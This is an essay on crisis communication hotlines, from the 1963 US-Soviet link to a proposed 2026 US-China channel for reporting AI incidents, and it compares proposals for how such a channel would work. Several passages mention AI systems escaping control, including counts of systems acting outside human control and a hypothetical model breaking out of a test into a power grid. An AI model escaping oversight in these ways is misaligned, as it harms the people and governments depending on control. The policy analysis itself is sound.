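American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It carried only text, although films show it as a red telephone. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected teleprinters in the two capitals, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language. Using text gave translators time to work accurately and leaders time to think, and it left a record of the exchange.

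The 1963 agreement reserved the hotline for emergencies and required each government to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line around the clock, often by sending passages from literature, so they knew it worked before an emergency.

The hotline's first major use was in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why, so that the Soviets would not mistake the flights for an American intervention. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

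Ruhl also mentions the hotline's use after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops stayed there for nine years, so the link did not resolve that dispute. He accepts that it is hard to judge how well hotlines work, because most messages are secret and nobody can rerun history without the hotlines.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that American calls on the hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the military line when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or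 when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

A call on the military line requires 48 hours' notice. If Kennedy had faced the same rule on the afternoon of 27 October 1962, he could not have spoken to Khrushchev until the 29th, the day by which the Joint Chiefs wanted to begin a full air attack.

A hotline delivers messages faster, but it does not give anyone a reason to answer. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a settlement, but in the Chinese cases Beijing could use silence to show displeasure. Chinese officials may also have avoided the telephone until their leaders had agreed on a position. The military line has been more useful when both sides wanted to talk. Ruhl cites reports that General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, used it in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack.

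### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the arrangements to include an emergency line and named out-of-control AI agents as a main risk.

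Xi's visit to Washington that week produced the formal commitment. Late on 25 September, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)" and a communication channel for "SI incidents"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording. The Chinese government's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentences but refers to "AI".

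"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition the American text would cover hardly any incident that could happen today. The dates also differ slightly, with the White House expecting the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

Bessent described the plan in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while continuing to compete. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said either government would be able to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models.

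The governments have published much less detail than their predecessors did in 1963. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blogger's account, adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report.

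This threshold matters because minor incidents are common. Huxiu cites CLTR, a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting outside human control in July 2026. If each government reported every such case, the staff would receive about ten notices a day and might miss the important one.

It is unclear whether the channel is working yet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's general call for cooperation on AI safety but does not mention the channel or a round of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, which Xinhua's account does not confirm. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as set for November.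 None of these reports confirms that it took place.

### Three proposals for the channel

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose a narrow channel for sharing technical facts about urgent incidents. Ruhl's earlier proposal is broader and is modeled on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for firmer obligations in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

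| | Karson and Koh | Ruhl | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents | Malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state groups | Accidents with civilian or military AI | Models that escape or go out of control |
| Obligation to report | None | Possibly advance notice of major training runs and new military systems | Set deadlines, with consequences for not reporting |
| Who runs it | Civilian agencies | A new line or the existing hotlines | Not specified |

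Karson and Koh would count as emergencies only sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They suggest that the US State Department and China's foreign ministry run the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in Washington and the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes have often disrupted military contacts. They also want staff to exchange routine messages between emergencies, much as the hotline's operators did. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the two governments need a habit of talking.

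Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a government to other channels. This is sensible once investigators know who was responsible, but they usually don't in the first hours of a cyberattack. Early notice may be most valuable when a government uses it to tell its rival that an attack came from a stolen or malfunctioning model and not from the government itself. The rule should therefore allow a government to report first and move the matter to another channel if the incident turns out to be a government's deliberate act.

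The Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded in spring 2026 is another difficult case, because the error came from an AI system but the danger came from a military operation. The two militaries promised in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so staff on each line might assume that the other was handling such an incident. Even with a clear rule about which line to use, American commanders might not have asked Beijing about the cargo because they feared warning the crew. If they had asked, a denial would not have convinced them. The channel might have been more useful afterwards, to explain why armed aircraft had approached the ship.

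A mandatory system would be hard to enforce, because neither government can punish a failure to report an incident it never discovers. Voluntary notices are a more realistic start, but either side could stay silent when a warning would matter most.

### When a company knows first

In 1962 the aircraft, radars and missiles all belonged to governments, but a company's engineers may be the first to notice that an AI model has escaped its controls. Neither president can report the escape until the company discloses it.

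If a company took the full 24 hours that California allows for a report, or the 72 that New York allows, a channel that delivered messages in five minutes would hardly shorten the delay. A company may also hesitate because it fears lawsuits or does not want a foreign government to learn about its product's failures.

Karson and Koh rely on CAISI to close this gap in the United States, because it already has agreements to test the major developers' models before release. They concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue against delaying the channel until it improves. They are probably right, since negotiating the channel will take time. But the agreement would be much more useful if each government also gave its developers a number to call at any hour and authorized an official to pass on the basic facts without waiting for a full investigation.

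### When a warning gives away a secret

A notice that a model has broken out of a test and into a power company's network also reveals that such a model exists. The details might help a rival copy the model or exploit the same weakness. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend AI talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and it gives them a reason to disclose less.

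An invented example shows how distrust could discourage rivals from using a channel. Suppose a clash caused by a misunderstanding would do a government 1,000 points of harm, and sending a notice would reveal secrets worth 30 points. If the notice would certainly prevent the misunderstanding, the government should send it whenever the chance of a clash is above 3 per cent. If the rival would believe the notice only half the time, the threshold rises to 6 per cent, so the government has reason to send fewer notices.

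The two governments could limit how much they reveal by agreeing on what a first notice contains. It could list the systems affected, the signs that others should look for and whether the incident is contained, and leave out how the model works. That would usually be enough for a first response. But the recipient could not use the notice to check whether the incident was an accident, and a government could send a false one to cover an attack. In 1962, Soviet officials used private contacts to deny that they were putting missiles in Cuba.

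### Whether the channel will change anything

Sceptics can point out that the 1962 crisis ended without a hotline because both leaders wanted it to end, while the Chinese lines often failed because one side did not want to talk. If the outcome depends on political will, another line adds little. A promise to set one up is also easy to make. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations with China.

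This argument is strong for deliberate confrontations but weaker for accidents. Johnson and Kosygin disagreed about the 1967 war, yet both had reason to avoid a fight over aircraft going to help a damaged ship. An AI incident that neither government intended could give Washington and Beijing a similar shared interest, and speed would then matter. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders personally (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). To achieve that, the channel would have to work even when Trump and Xi are on bad terms.

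The first signs of progress would be named operators, a shared list of reportable incidents, and regular tests with recorded response times. Prompt replies in calm months would show that the equipment and staff were ready, but not that anyone would answer in a crisis. A line that stayed open through a dispute over Taiwan or chips would be much better evidence. The most convincing evidence would be a prompt warning from one government about an embarrassing incident that the other was unlikely to discover by itself, although both might keep such a warning secret for years.
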